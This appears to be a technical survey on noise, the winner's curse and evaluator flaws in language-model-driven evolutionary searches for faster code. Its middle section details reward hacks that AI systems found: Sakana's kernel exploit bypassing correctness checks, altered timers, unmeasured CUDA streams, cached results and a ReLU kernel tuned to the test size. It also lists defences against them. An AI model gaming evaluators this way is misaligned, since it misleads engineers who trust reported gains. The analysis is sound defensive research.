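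*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that good candidates exist but selection fails to find them. It studies systems that improve an AI agent by editing its prompts, memories or other material without changing the underlying model. In one experiment, a model wrote 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for working at a computer's command line. The researchers tested each skill on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems. Each selection method used only the first one or two attempts, and the researchers used the remaining attempts to measure true quality.

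Choosing whichever of two skills did better on its first attempt picked the truly better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Having language models read the full record of an attempt did not help. The paper also reports that harmful skills made up 30.5% of the pool but 62.1% of those accepted. The second figure is uncertain by 43 percentage points either way, so it does not show that selection raised the share of harmful skills.

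The researchers then re-examined every version that two evolution methods had produced on Terminal-Bench in eight runs each. The runs had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points on their validation tasks, with one attempt per task. With eight new attempts per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points, so essentially all of the recorded progress had been luck.

The evidence that better candidates existed is weaker. In a second pool of 100 skills, the best succeeded in 57.5% of 160 attempts, against an average of 49.2%. A success rate based on 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could score almost 10 points above average by luck alone. In a better comparison, Zeng and colleagues estimated that picking the best of the 100 skills separately for each task would raise the success rate to 61.8%, compared with 58.4% if the skills were all equally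 good. The 3.4-point gap suggests real but small differences between the skills.

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, found a similar overstatement when using evolutionary search to combine small language models into systems that write and repair code. Scores from single evaluations fell by 5 to 7% when he repeated the evaluations five times. The winner's curse within the search can't explain all of the drop, because one of the four systems was a single model that the search had not selected. Scores during the search were also a poor guide to final results. A run whose best system solved 22 of 25 problems during the search later averaged 93.8 out of 164, while a run whose best system solved 21 averaged 98.2. That difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests.

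### What carries over to runtime

The formulas apply to any noisy score, but the sizes of the effects in these experiments do not transfer to runtime. What matters is the ratio of true spread to noise. For two candidates with bell-shaped true speeds and errors, the chance that the faster-looking one is really faster is:

1/2 + arcsin(s / √(s² + e²)) / π

In the timing example, with a spread of 2% and noise of 3%, the faster-scoring of two programs is really faster 69% of the time with single timings and 85% with averages of nine. The comparison would be close to a coin toss only if the noise were many times larger than the real differences, as it is when the score is a single pass or fail. A skill that succeeds half the time produces results with a standard deviation of 50 points, while the real differences between skills were probably only a few points.

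Repeating a measurement also helps less in Hu and Tang's loops than it does with runtimes. An instruction that happens to suit 16 particular questions will suit them in every round, so asking the same questions again gives almost the same error. Much of the noise in a runtime changes from one timing or restart to the next, so repeats reduce it.

Choosing workloads is more like choosing questions. A candidate that happens to be fast on the test list of 10,000 records will be fast on it every time, so repeating the measurement won't show that it is slower on other lists. With few workloads, a search can accumulate changes that help only on those workloads, just as the loops did with 16 questions. Using more workloads, or changing them during the search, addresses this. Hu and Tang drew new questions in every round, but this did not increase the final gain in the one setting they tested, over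 three runs.

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to searches that evolve programs. They note that these searches have made steady gains in areas such as GPU kernels, and attribute this partly to code being deterministic and taking few resources to re-evaluate. Runtime lies between their two cases because its measurements vary between runs even when the program is deterministic.

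### Remedies and their cost

Suppose a round has 16 candidates, each timed once with 3% noise. To avoid false improvements, an engineer can rerun all of them, the incumbent, or the few that look best.

| Remedy | Extra runs per round | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine timings of every candidate | 128 | Most of the candidates' luck | A lucky stored time for the incumbent |
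| Nine new timings of the incumbent | 9 | Most of the incumbent's luck | The winning candidate's luck |
| A minimum margin | None | Many false improvements | The wrong order of candidates; lost small gains |
| A significance test able to detect a 2% gain in one candidate | About 70 | Most false improvements | Errors from testing many candidates |
| Nine new timings of the incumbent and the top four candidates | 45 | Most of the luck in the final comparison | Good candidates that placed fifth or lower |

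The last remedy, re-timing only the top four candidates, achieves most of the benefit of timing all 16 nine times, with 52 timings instead of 144. Under the same bell-shaped distributions, the candidate that wins the second comparison is really about 2.9% faster than the average of the original 16, compared with 2.0% when each candidate is timed once and 3.2% when each is timed nine times. The evaluator must estimate the gain from the new timings alone, because these four were chosen for their high first readings. Choosing the best of the four new averages still causes a small winner's curse, which overstates the gain by about half a percentage point.

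A minimum margin costs no runs, but the right margin depends on the candidates. Let μ be the average true gain of a candidate over the incumbent, which is negative if most edits do harm. If the incumbent's time is accurate, a candidate with measured gain m has an expected true gain of:

μ + (m − μ) × s² / (s² + e²)

A candidate's expected true gain is positive when its measured gain m exceeds −μ × e²/s², where μ is the average candidate's true gain over the incumbent, s is the spread of true gains and e is the timing noise. If the average candidate is 2% slower than the incumbent, the spread is 2% and the noise is 3%, the margin should be 2 × 9/4 = 4.5%. Averaging nine timings reduces it to 0.5%. If the average candidate is as fast as the incumbent, the best margin is zero, so the search should accept any measured gain in that round. If the spread later falls to 1% while the average candidate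 remains 2% slower, the margin for single timings rises to 18%, which hardly any candidate could reach. The search would then need more repeats, and it may also be running out of improvements.

A fixed margin, such as 3%, can therefore be too strict early in a search and too lenient later. It also fails if the evaluator gives a program enough attempts to pass it, as with the copy that Oliaro and colleagues' system timed 54 times. Hu and Tang set the margin with a formula of this kind, using an estimate from earlier runs. This improved single decisions on fresh data but not whole runs, where each decision affects what the search tries next.

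Significance tests also produce more false positives when a search applies them to many candidates. If 16 candidates are all as fast as the incumbent and their timing errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. Of 1,000 such candidates, about 50 would pass. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates prevents most of these false positives, but then a real gain of 2% needs many more timings to pass. Testing only the best-looking candidate does not solve the problem if the test uses the same timings that made it look best.

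A fixed number of timings is also wasteful when the gain is large. PACE, a test that Hu and Tang took from earlier work, checks the evidence after every comparison. For timing, it could work as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and times the candidate and the incumbent in pairs.
2. If the candidate is faster, the evaluator multiplies the stake by 1.5. If it is slower, it multiplies the stake by 0.5.
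3. It accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, and rejects it after a set number of pairs.

An equally fast candidate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many pairs the evaluator runs. A candidate that is 10% faster wins almost every pair and usually reaches 20 in eight pairs. With 3% noise in each timing, a candidate that is 2% faster wins only about 68% of pairs and needs around 55 pairs to reach 20. The 5% limit applies to one candidate tested on new timings, so a search that tests hundreds of candidates would need a target higher than 20.

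A few measurements that played no part in selection can correct a search's estimate of its improvement, whatever rule the search uses. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 new questions each, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the search with 16 questions. The search's estimate of its gain had a typical error of 15.5 points and was 10.8 points too high on average. With the new questions, the bias disappeared and the typical error fell to 5.7 points. That was still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so the check could detect a large overestimate but not confirm a small improvement.

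### More repeats or more candidates

Repeating a measurement takes time that the search could spend on another candidate. The theory of noisy evolutionary search distinguishes explicit averaging, which measures each candidate several times, from implicit averaging, which relies on a larger population. In a large population, many candidates share the same good idea, so the idea can survive even if noise lowers some of their scores.

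The table uses the formula for the real lead to compare different ways of dividing 144 runs within a single round, again with a true spread of 2% and noise of 3%.

| Candidates | Timings of each | Measured lead of the best | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 72 | 2 | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| 36 | 4 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 9 | 4.0% | 3.2% |

Around four timings per candidate is best, but anything from two to nine comes close. Similarly, Bouras and colleagues found three samples the best compromise when tuning code for speed, and McAndrews recommends three to five evaluations per candidate. Repeated timings are worthwhile only when the noise is large compared with the real differences between candidates. If the noise were only 1%, timing 144 candidates once each would do better than timing 72 twice each.

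The table counts only the runs, and leaves out the tokens and time a language model needs to write each candidate. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per candidate, depending on the search system and the task. Including the tokens and time shifts the balance towards more repeats.

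Hu and Tang tested two prompt optimisers with 16 and with 256 validation questions. GEPA, which evolves prompts, had a fixed number of evaluations, so it could score many candidates roughly or a few accurately. It accumulated 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256. Its real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, so the larger number of candidates made up for the less accurate scores. MIPROv2, which chooses from a set of prompts written in advance, had the same number of candidates in both cases, and using 256 questions instead of 16 raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

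A larger population can compensate for noise only up to a point. Noise also limits how close a search can get to the best possible program, because the remaining gains eventually become too small to recognise. Hu and Tang compare this with the limits on progress that Arnold and Beyer derived for evolution strategies, an older family of methods that search over lists of numbers. Some of those methods average the numbers of several selected parents, which also averages out some of the luck in their scores. Programs can't be averaged this way, so timing the leading programs again as the gains shrink is more important in a search over code.

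### Differences between search runs

Even if scores are measured without error, two runs of the same search can end with different programs, because the language model writes different candidates and each accepted candidate affects later ones. Timing each program more times does not reduce this variation, so comparing two search methods requires several complete runs of each.

Published comparisons rarely have them. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution, in which the new method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the results averaged more than one run, and none gave an estimate of the variation. In their own experiments on Terminal-Bench, the result of a single run typically had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. To detect a difference of 3.4 points with 80% probability would then take:

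2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23 runs of each method

With one run each, the best of four methods came first only 33% of the time, against 25% for a random guess.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied the same problem in searches that evolve programs. They ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 candidates per run. The systems were OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs. One task, Cloudcast, was to plan data transfers between cloud regions at the lowest cost. The table shows the Cloudcast scores, multiplied by 1,000.

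| System | Average of single runs | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX's typical run is poor, but its best run scored higher than every run of the other two. On these scores, it is the worst choice for someone who can do only one run and the best for someone who can do 40. On the Heilbronn problem, a geometry task, the lead also changed from AdaEvolve to EvoX. The leader stayed the same on the other three tasks, although AdaEvolve's large lead on one of them came from a flaw in the scoring program.

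The first column is an average over 40 runs, so the reversal does not depend on one unlucky run of EvoX. The second column is less certain because only 40 runs are available, so each best-of-40 score comes from a single run and another 40 could produce a different leader. This matters most for the Heilbronn problem, where EvoX finished less than 1% ahead. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast is also doubtful, because the simulator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the program itself submits, and a plan can therefore appear to cost a fraction of its true price. In their study of token use, which covers the same systems and tasks, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's top-scoring program had a cost understated in this way. After they removed it, EvoX and AdaEvolve did about equally well for the same number of tokens.

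The best way to divide the budget into runs also depended on the method. With a tenth of the full budget on the PRISM task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 candidates and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The same group found that AdaEvolve used about 1.5 times as many tokens per candidate on average as OpenEvolve, because of its prompts and extra model calls. Part of AdaEvolve's lead at an equal number of candidates may therefore come from a larger token budget.

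Because results vary between runs, an engineer who only wants a fast program can run the search several times and keep the best result. If the score is exact, lucky readings can't affect this choice, but flaws in the evaluator still can. With measured runtimes, picking the fastest recorded time among 40 winners would again favour a lucky reading. She should time the winners again under the same conditions and choose using the new measurements.

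## Programs that raise the score without running faster

Timing the winners again corrects lucky measurements, but a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator gets the same false score every time. Because the score is high, the search keeps the program, rewrites it and shows it to the language model as a good example. Even a rare exploit can therefore come to dominate a run. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an exploit, a search that tests 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

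### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), translates a PyTorch operation into a working kernel and then evolves the kernel to run faster. In each round, language models see up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and write four new ones. The paper reports kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those 186 and speedups of 50 or more on a few operations. The largest figures appeared in the headline of a news article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

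Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Within days, a Twitter user called @main_horse found that some had passed without a real correctness check, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) compared to a student marking their own homework. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a program avoid the check, so a wrong program could receive a full speedup score.

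Sakana admitted the flaw in a statement, saying the exploit had worked "in a number of cases". The revised paper says "a small percentage of cases", but neither source gives a figure. The company said it had since made the evaluator more robust. The paper says the team checks its top kernels on a range of inputs and looks for trivial code, but it credits the outsider with finding this flaw.

The same six researchers later examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 after they removed the problems they considered compromised.

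One of the removed kernels shows how hard it is to define an exploit. It multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The kernel just scales each row, for a speedup of 51 over the PyTorch reference. The fault lies in the reference, a weak baseline that does not take advantage of the zeros. The kernel's output is correct for every input, and anyone who had been using the reference would really save this time.

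The other kernel has a speedup of 124. Its task includes softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. In this task each list has only one number, so the share is always 1. The two steps after softmax turn this 1 into another fixed number, so the final output is the same for every input. The kernel writes this constant. Its source code also contains the long calculation that the task describes, but never uses the result, so the compiler can remove it. The output is also correct for every input, so no correctness test could reject the kernel. This shortcut would be useful to a company whose slow program always returned the same number, but it doesn't show skill at writing kernels, which the benchmark is supposed to measure.

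Cheating therefore explains only part of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49. Of the 200 problems, 88 are on the researchers' lists, about 60 of them only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the reference program to be inefficient. The average was also sensitive to a few extreme results. If 3.13 is an arithmetic mean over all 200 problems, the two kernels described above account for 0.87 of it.

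### What exploits target

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench provides the most detailed count of exploits. When Lin and colleagues ran their AI optimiser on the benchmark's problems, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The last row of the table covers all exploits other than the four most common kinds.

| What the submission did | Target | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
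| Calculated at a lower precision than the task required | Correctness check | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced a function that the evaluator used for timing | Clock | 134 | 3.3% |
| Ran work on a CUDA stream that the clock did not cover | Clock | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned a result stored during an earlier run | Repetition of the test | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | Clock or repetition | 29 | 0.7% |

Some programs shorten their measured runtime while doing the same work. They either alter the timing function or run part of the work where the timer does not measure it. This falsifies the runtime itself, so it affects every score calculated from it.

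Some programs exploit the correctness check to get a wrong or incomplete result accepted, as in Sakana's memory exploit. Lower precision is less clear-cut, because rounding is often a legitimate way to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it if the input and output formats match the task and the result stays within a tight tolerance. The TF32 baseline in KernelBench-Verified uses such rounding as normal practice. Whether a lower-precision program counts as an exploit depends on the tolerance the engineer chooses.

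A third family relies on the evaluator running the same program many times. A program can do the work once, while the evaluator is checking its output, and return the stored result during the timed runs. One case in SOL-ExecBench used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations and replays them. The first pass computed the correct output, but the recording missed the main kernel, so every timed replay did almost nothing. A simple programming mistake could have this effect, and the search would reward it as much as a deliberate trick.

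When test inputs cover only a narrow range, a program can skip work that those inputs do not need. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the array had the size used in the test, the kernel returned the input untouched, and it scored a speedup of 374. For any other size, it ran an ordinary ReLU kernel.

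The last kind of program exploits the wording of the task. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench problems because the correct output is always zero. A program can solve these by returning zeros without calculating anything, for a speedup of 30 to 200 times. In larger software projects, a program can become faster by losing features that the tests do not cover.

Shetty and Jain (2025) observed this in GSO, the benchmark based on real code repositories, along with stored results and code fitted to the test inputs. On average, they classified 30% of the models' solutions as reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests, so only about two fifths of the hacks failed the tests. For OpenAI's o3 model, this second figure was as high as 30%.

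These rates are not directly comparable because NVIDIA's optimiser submitted many versions of each kernel and built on earlier ones, GSO counted attempts at whole projects, and each team used its own distinction between an exploit and an optimisation. They also include only the exploits that researchers detected. Still, they show that the problem is not confined to one company or type of task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, also found explicit cases in two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

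### How the form of the fitness matters

Suppose a search has three legitimate programs that take 20, 25 and 50 milliseconds. The baseline takes 100 milliseconds, and the hardware limit is 10 milliseconds. The search then produces an exploit with a false speedup of 374, or a runtime of 0.27 milliseconds. The table shows the exploit's chance of becoming the next parent. The score-weighted rows use the same matched temperatures as before.

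| Selection rule and score | Exploit's score | Best honest score | Exploit's chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-weighted, speedup | 374 | 5 | Almost 100% |
| Score-weighted, logarithm of speedup | 5.9 | 1.6 | Almost 100% |
| Score-weighted, negated runtime | −0.27 | −20 | 81% |
| Score-weighted, SOL score capped at 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 73% |
| Rank-based, α = 1 | First | Second | 48% |

Speedup has no upper bound, so one exploit can stop a search from exploring honest programs. Taking the logarithm shrinks the exploit's lead, but not enough to help at this temperature. Negated runtime and the capped SOL score are bounded above, which leaves the honest programs about a one in four or five chance of being selected. The SOL score needs its cap because this exploit's runtime is below the limit, so the uncapped formula gives it 1.12.

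Bounding the score reduces the exploit's lead, but the exploit still ranks first on every scale, so an engineer who picks the best-scoring program at the end will pick it. The exploit can also spread through the prompts. Sakana's system sorted earlier kernels in the prompt from slowest to fastest, so an exploit would have appeared last, as the best example, whatever the scale.

When the evaluator averages speedups across workloads, the type of mean determines how much an exploit on one workload raises the score. If an exploit reaches a speedup of 374 on one of ten workloads and leaves the rest unchanged, its arithmetic mean is 38.3, its geometric mean 1.81 and its harmonic mean 1.11. Of the three, only the harmonic mean ranks it below a program that really runs 1.2 times as fast on every workload. Even the harmonic mean fails to do this if the exploit works on all ten workloads, as altering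 the clock would.

A minimum speedup helps only when exploits produce small gains. Shetty and Jain found that GSO filtered out many hacks by requiring 95% of the expert's speedup, and that stricter thresholds filtered out more. The kernel exploits with speedups of 51, 124 and 374 times would pass almost any threshold.

One advantage of reporting an absolute runtime is that it can be checked against the limits of the hardware. The ReLU test used an array of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, each four bytes long. Reading the array once and writing the output moves about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200 chip's 4.8 terabytes per second. For the reported speedup of 374 to be real, PyTorch would have had to take about a second for one of its simplest operations. That is possible in principle if the baseline was very poor, but a runtime of a hundredth of a millisecond would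 be impossible whatever the baseline, because the chip can't move the data that fast.

This check needs both a runtime and a limit. It works just as well for a search that scores speedup, provided the evaluator also stores the times. It misses any exploit that keeps the runtime above the limit. For example, if lower precision cuts a program's runtime from 40 to 25 milliseconds, a check with a limit of 10 milliseconds does not flag it.

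The check can also reject a legitimate speedup. Multiplying two full n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, but if one matrix is diagonal, scaling the rows of the other gives the same result in only n². A limit based on the reference program's operations could therefore make the diagonal-matrix kernel's runtime look impossible, although its output and runtime were both genuine. A time below the limit is a reason to inspect a program but should not disqualify it automatically.

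With a relative measure, the evaluator must also protect the baseline's runtime. A candidate that can interfere with the baseline's run can raise its speedup by making the baseline slower. Timing both programs side by side reduces the effect of drift but makes such interference easier unless they run in separate processes. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by measuring the reference separately and passing the result to the process that runs the candidate. With an absolute score, slowing the baseline has no effect, but every other kind of exploit remains possible.

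### Defences and their gaps

No single defence covers all the families, and most defences reject some legitimate programs or take time that the search could spend on other candidates.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | Wrong output on the test inputs | False timings, flaws in the gate itself | Little computing time |
| Hidden and varied inputs | Shortcuts tied to known values or sizes | False timings, tasks with a constant answer | More test runs |
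| Isolated timer | Altered clocks, unmeasured work, stored results | Wrong answers that pass the gate | Some legitimate techniques |
| Restricted edits | Changes to code outside the permitted part | Shortcuts inside it | Possibly the best solution |
| Model judges | Suspicious code, even if its output is correct | Unfamiliar tricks, code they cannot read | Model calls and false alarms |
| Human review | Changes that defeat the purpose of the task | Well-disguised shortcuts | Expert time, so it covers few programs |
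| Attack and repair | Flaws that a trial search finds | Flaws that only a longer search finds | Trial runs and rescoring |

### Inputs and timers

Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests use the original inputs and copies of them multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the false ReLU kernel and caught more failures than the other two changes. All the tests use the same array sizes, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster.

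An evaluator for a program that must handle many input sizes needs to vary both the sizes and the values of its test inputs. Changing only the values misses programs that are fast or correct at a single size. When Lange and colleagues tried their evolved kernels on new sizes, two simple ones lost some of their speed advantage, while a more complex one kept it. New sizes alone would not have exposed the ReLU kernel, because it worked properly on every size except the one in the original test.

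A kernel that fails a hidden test may have a bug rather than an exploit. One of GPT-5.5's kernels used a quick formula for variance, a measure of how spread out numbers are. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. The search should reject such a program too, so the gate does not have to distinguish mistakes from exploits, though an engineer who wants to report a rate of reward hacking has to.

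Hidden test inputs can become less useful for catching errors during a search. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it failed could adjust its code to pass that test without fixing the underlying error. An evolutionary search gives such feedback hundreds or thousands of times. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can report a failure without giving details, draw new random inputs for each candidate, and keep a final set that the search never uses. If the new inputs are also used to measure runtime, the engineer should time the baseline on the same inputs, because their difficulty may vary.

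Zhang and colleagues changed the inputs for the correctness tests but timed every kernel on the original inputs. The runtimes are therefore comparable with other KernelBench results, but one cannot tell from them whether a kernel that is correct on all four input sets is fast only on the original set.

The timer needs separate protection. In SOL-ExecBench, each submission shares a process with the code that times it, so the evaluator checks that nothing has replaced the timing functions. It also counts active threads and waits for unfinished GPU work before stopping the clock. It requires an ordinary array as output because some submissions returned an object that did its calculation only when the evaluator compared it with the right answer. The evaluator also moves the data by 256 bytes before each run so that programs cannot recognise a repeated input by its location in memory.

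SOL-ExecBench's ban on CUDA streams also restricts legitimate programs. Its reliance on PyTorch's memory management can put other kinds of kernels at a disadvantage when a problem needs more than half of the chip's memory. Lin and colleagues consider the ban on streams acceptable because large kernels seldom gain much from them, but programs that do many small tasks may gain more.

If a program runs for seconds, timing it from a separate process that the program cannot change can prevent much of this cheating. The measured time then includes starting the program and passing it data, which adds little to a run of several seconds but would take far longer than a kernel that finishes in a tenth of a millisecond.

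### Limiting what the model can change and see

AlphaEvolve's marker comments restrict its changes to part of a program, and in the matrix-multiplication project it could change only the block size. A full rewrite gives the model more opportunities than a small edit to remove a feature, change the form of the output or replace a function that the evaluator depends on. It also takes longer to review, because the engineer has to read more than a few changed lines.

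Restrictions work only if the evaluator also limits what it accepts from the program. In the Cloudcast task, for example, a program could understate prices because it supplied the network data itself. It could not have done so if the evaluator had accepted only a route and looked up the prices itself. This design is safer for systems research in general, where a candidate often produces a plan and a simulator calculates its performance.

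A tight restriction on edits may exclude the best program. If the company with the duplicate records had allowed changes only to the function that compares two records, the search could have found candidate A's length check but not candidate B's fingerprints, which require storing the records differently. An engineer can start with small edits, then allow larger ones and apply stricter checks when progress stops.

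The prompt can also reveal information that helps a model exploit the test. Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and array sizes from the prompt and had the models write new kernels for the problems where they had found hacks. None of the earlier hacks still worked. But Lange and colleagues found that adding the input sizes to the prompt can lead to faster kernels, so hiding them may prevent real speedups. Giving the model the sizes but not the values would keep most of the useful information and remove what made the ReLU shortcut possible.

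Telling the model not to cheat is a weak defence. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an attempt to prevent reward hacking on a task from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the model had to make a training script run faster. Adding a sentence to the prompt that prohibited copying the reference model and required training a new one made no difference. This was an informal test on one task, but METR's own changes to the prompt had not helped much either. Even if an instruction made exploits less common, an evolutionary search would still select the few that occurred.

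### Model judges and human reviewers

Correctness tests check only a program's output, but a reviewer can also read the code that produced it. GSO's detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and rules for telling an improvement from a hack. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. Shetty and Jain developed the rules by manually checking hundreds of hacks that the detector had flagged. Such checks reveal false alarms but not missed hacks, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 30%. Voting also reduces only random errors, because GPT-5 could misjudge the same trick every time.

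Zhang and colleagues used two models to judge the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the baseline and hidden-test corrections. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers read these six and found that four were hacks and two were legitimate kernels written for a particular size. Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms, but it misses any hack that only one of them flags.

False alarms matter more when exploits are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and a judge flags 90% of exploits and 5% of honest programs. It would flag nine exploits and about 50 honest programs, so automatic rejection would mostly remove honest work. The rejected programs could include the most original ones, which may look least like the reference. It is better to judge only candidates that are about to become the incumbent and send the flagged ones to a person.

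Lange and colleagues used model judges for a different purpose, to filter out kernels likely to fail before spending GPU time on them. Three judges looked for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. The models wrote eight kernels in each round, and only the four that the judges rated highest ran on the GPU. For kernels used to run a model rather than train it, this raised the share of valid ones from 55–70% to 80–85%. The judges were useful because a proper test followed, since 73% accuracy on numerical errors would be far too low for a correctness gate.

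A judge also has to be able to read the program. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which hid the calculation from anyone reviewing the source. The kernel with a speedup of 124 was a milder case, because its source contained a full calculation that had no effect. An evaluator can refuse compiled code and build every candidate from source, but it cannot rule out misleading source code.

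Reviewing every candidate by hand takes too long. Sakana's archive, for example, contained more than 17,000 kernels that its evaluator had marked as correct. Lin and colleagues reserve human review for programs that are about to become a new scoring baseline, where an undetected exploit would affect all later scores. Similarly, in a search, a person can review any program that beats the incumbent by a large margin before it becomes the new incumbent. The reviewer should ask the engineer or the model to explain how the program saves time. A 20% gain may come from many small changes, but a 374-fold speedup needs a simple explanation, such as a better algorithm or a bad baseline.

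### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Before starting a long run, an engineer can check the evaluator for flaws by giving it programs that should fail, such as ones that return an empty list, the same answer every time or their own input. She can then run a short trial search, which is a harder test because the model may write something she did not think of. Lin and colleagues ran their optimiser on every candidate problem for SOL-ExecBench and removed those whose wording allowed a shortcut.

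A company with only one program to speed up cannot drop the problem when a candidate exploits the evaluator, so it has to repair the evaluator and try again. Each repair can create new gaps or reject legitimate programs. The company should keep every exploit it finds as a permanent test, along with a few unusual but legitimate programs that the evaluator must still accept.

If a researcher discovers an exploit during the main search, she should repair the evaluator, rescore the whole archive and restart from the best program that passes. Deleting only the program where she found the exploit is not enough, because its descendants may contain the same shortcut and the language model may have copied it from prompts into other candidates. Legitimate programs that the exploit displaced may no longer be in the archive, so the search should also save every candidate's code, including those it discards.

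## Confirming that the winner is faster where it will be used

Even a flawless evaluator tests programs only on the workloads and the machine used in the search. Before installing the winner, an engineer should test it under conditions that come steadily closer to everyday use:

1. Freeze the winner by saving its code and making no further changes.
2. Time it again on the workloads from the search, next to the current version of the baseline.
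3. Time both programs on workloads that played no part in the search.
4. Repeat the test on each type of machine that will run the program.
5. Install the winner and measure the whole system.

Doing the checks in this order shows where a gain disappears. The table uses invented figures for candidate B, the program that removes duplicate customer records. In the last row, a nightly job runs the program on 1,000 lists.

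| Check | Baseline | Candidate B | Speedup | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the search | 40 ms | 20 ms | 2.00 | |
| New timing | 36 ms | 21 ms | 1.71 | A library update helped the baseline, and B's first timing was lucky |
| New customer lists | 33 ms | 22 ms | 1.50 | The new lists suit B less well |
| Company's servers | 28 ms | 20 ms | 1.40 | The servers speed up the baseline more |
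| Whole nightly job | 280 s | 272 s | 1.03 | The program takes only a tenth of the job's time |

If the engineer had gone straight to the new lists, she could not have told whether the program won because of a lucky timing (the winner's curse) or because it fits only the old list.

Freezing the code keeps the later checks independent of the search. If she edits the program after seeing its results on the new lists and then retests it on them, those lists have become part of the search. She also needs to keep the code itself, because rerunning the prompt that produced it will rarely give the same code. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took 36 programs that had set a new best score in a search and reran the prompt behind each one ten times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none was identical to the original, and the median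 replay reached 76% of the original's score.

### Workloads outside the search

Novikov and colleagues held back workloads in two ways when they used AlphaEvolve at Google. For the matrix-multiplication kernel, they collected input sizes from the kernel's real users and kept half of them out of the search. For a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, they ran the search on a simulator with historical data, then tested the winner on more recent data. The second test is harder to pass if usage changes over time, and it is closer to the conditions the winner will face once installed.

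*Metal-Sci* gives the most detailed results on runtime and reports speeds measured during the search separately from those measured afterwards. Its tasks are ten scientific calculations for Apple graphics chips. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best kernel so far, making ten rewrites on most tasks, and the evaluator runs each one on three input sizes. The fitness is the geometric mean, over the three sizes, of the fraction of the hardware limit that the kernel reaches. It is not a speedup over Apple's libraries or any other program. A wrong result at any size gives a score of zero. After the search, the winner runs once on a fourth size, and the model never receives the result.

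The table gives some of the winners' speedups over the starting kernel.

| Calculation | Model | Three sizes in the search | New size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Fourier transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Random sampling | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong output |
| Random sampling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Random sampling | GPT-5.5 | 7.19 | 18.6 |
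| Plasma equilibrium | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| Gravity between many bodies | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.83 | 1.24 |

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform has fast routines for lengths of 32, 64 and 128, the three lengths used in the search. For any other length, it uses a textbook method that needs about N² operations, while the starting kernel needs about N log N. At the new length of 256, it does roughly 32 times as much arithmetic per result as the starting kernel and takes more than four times as long.

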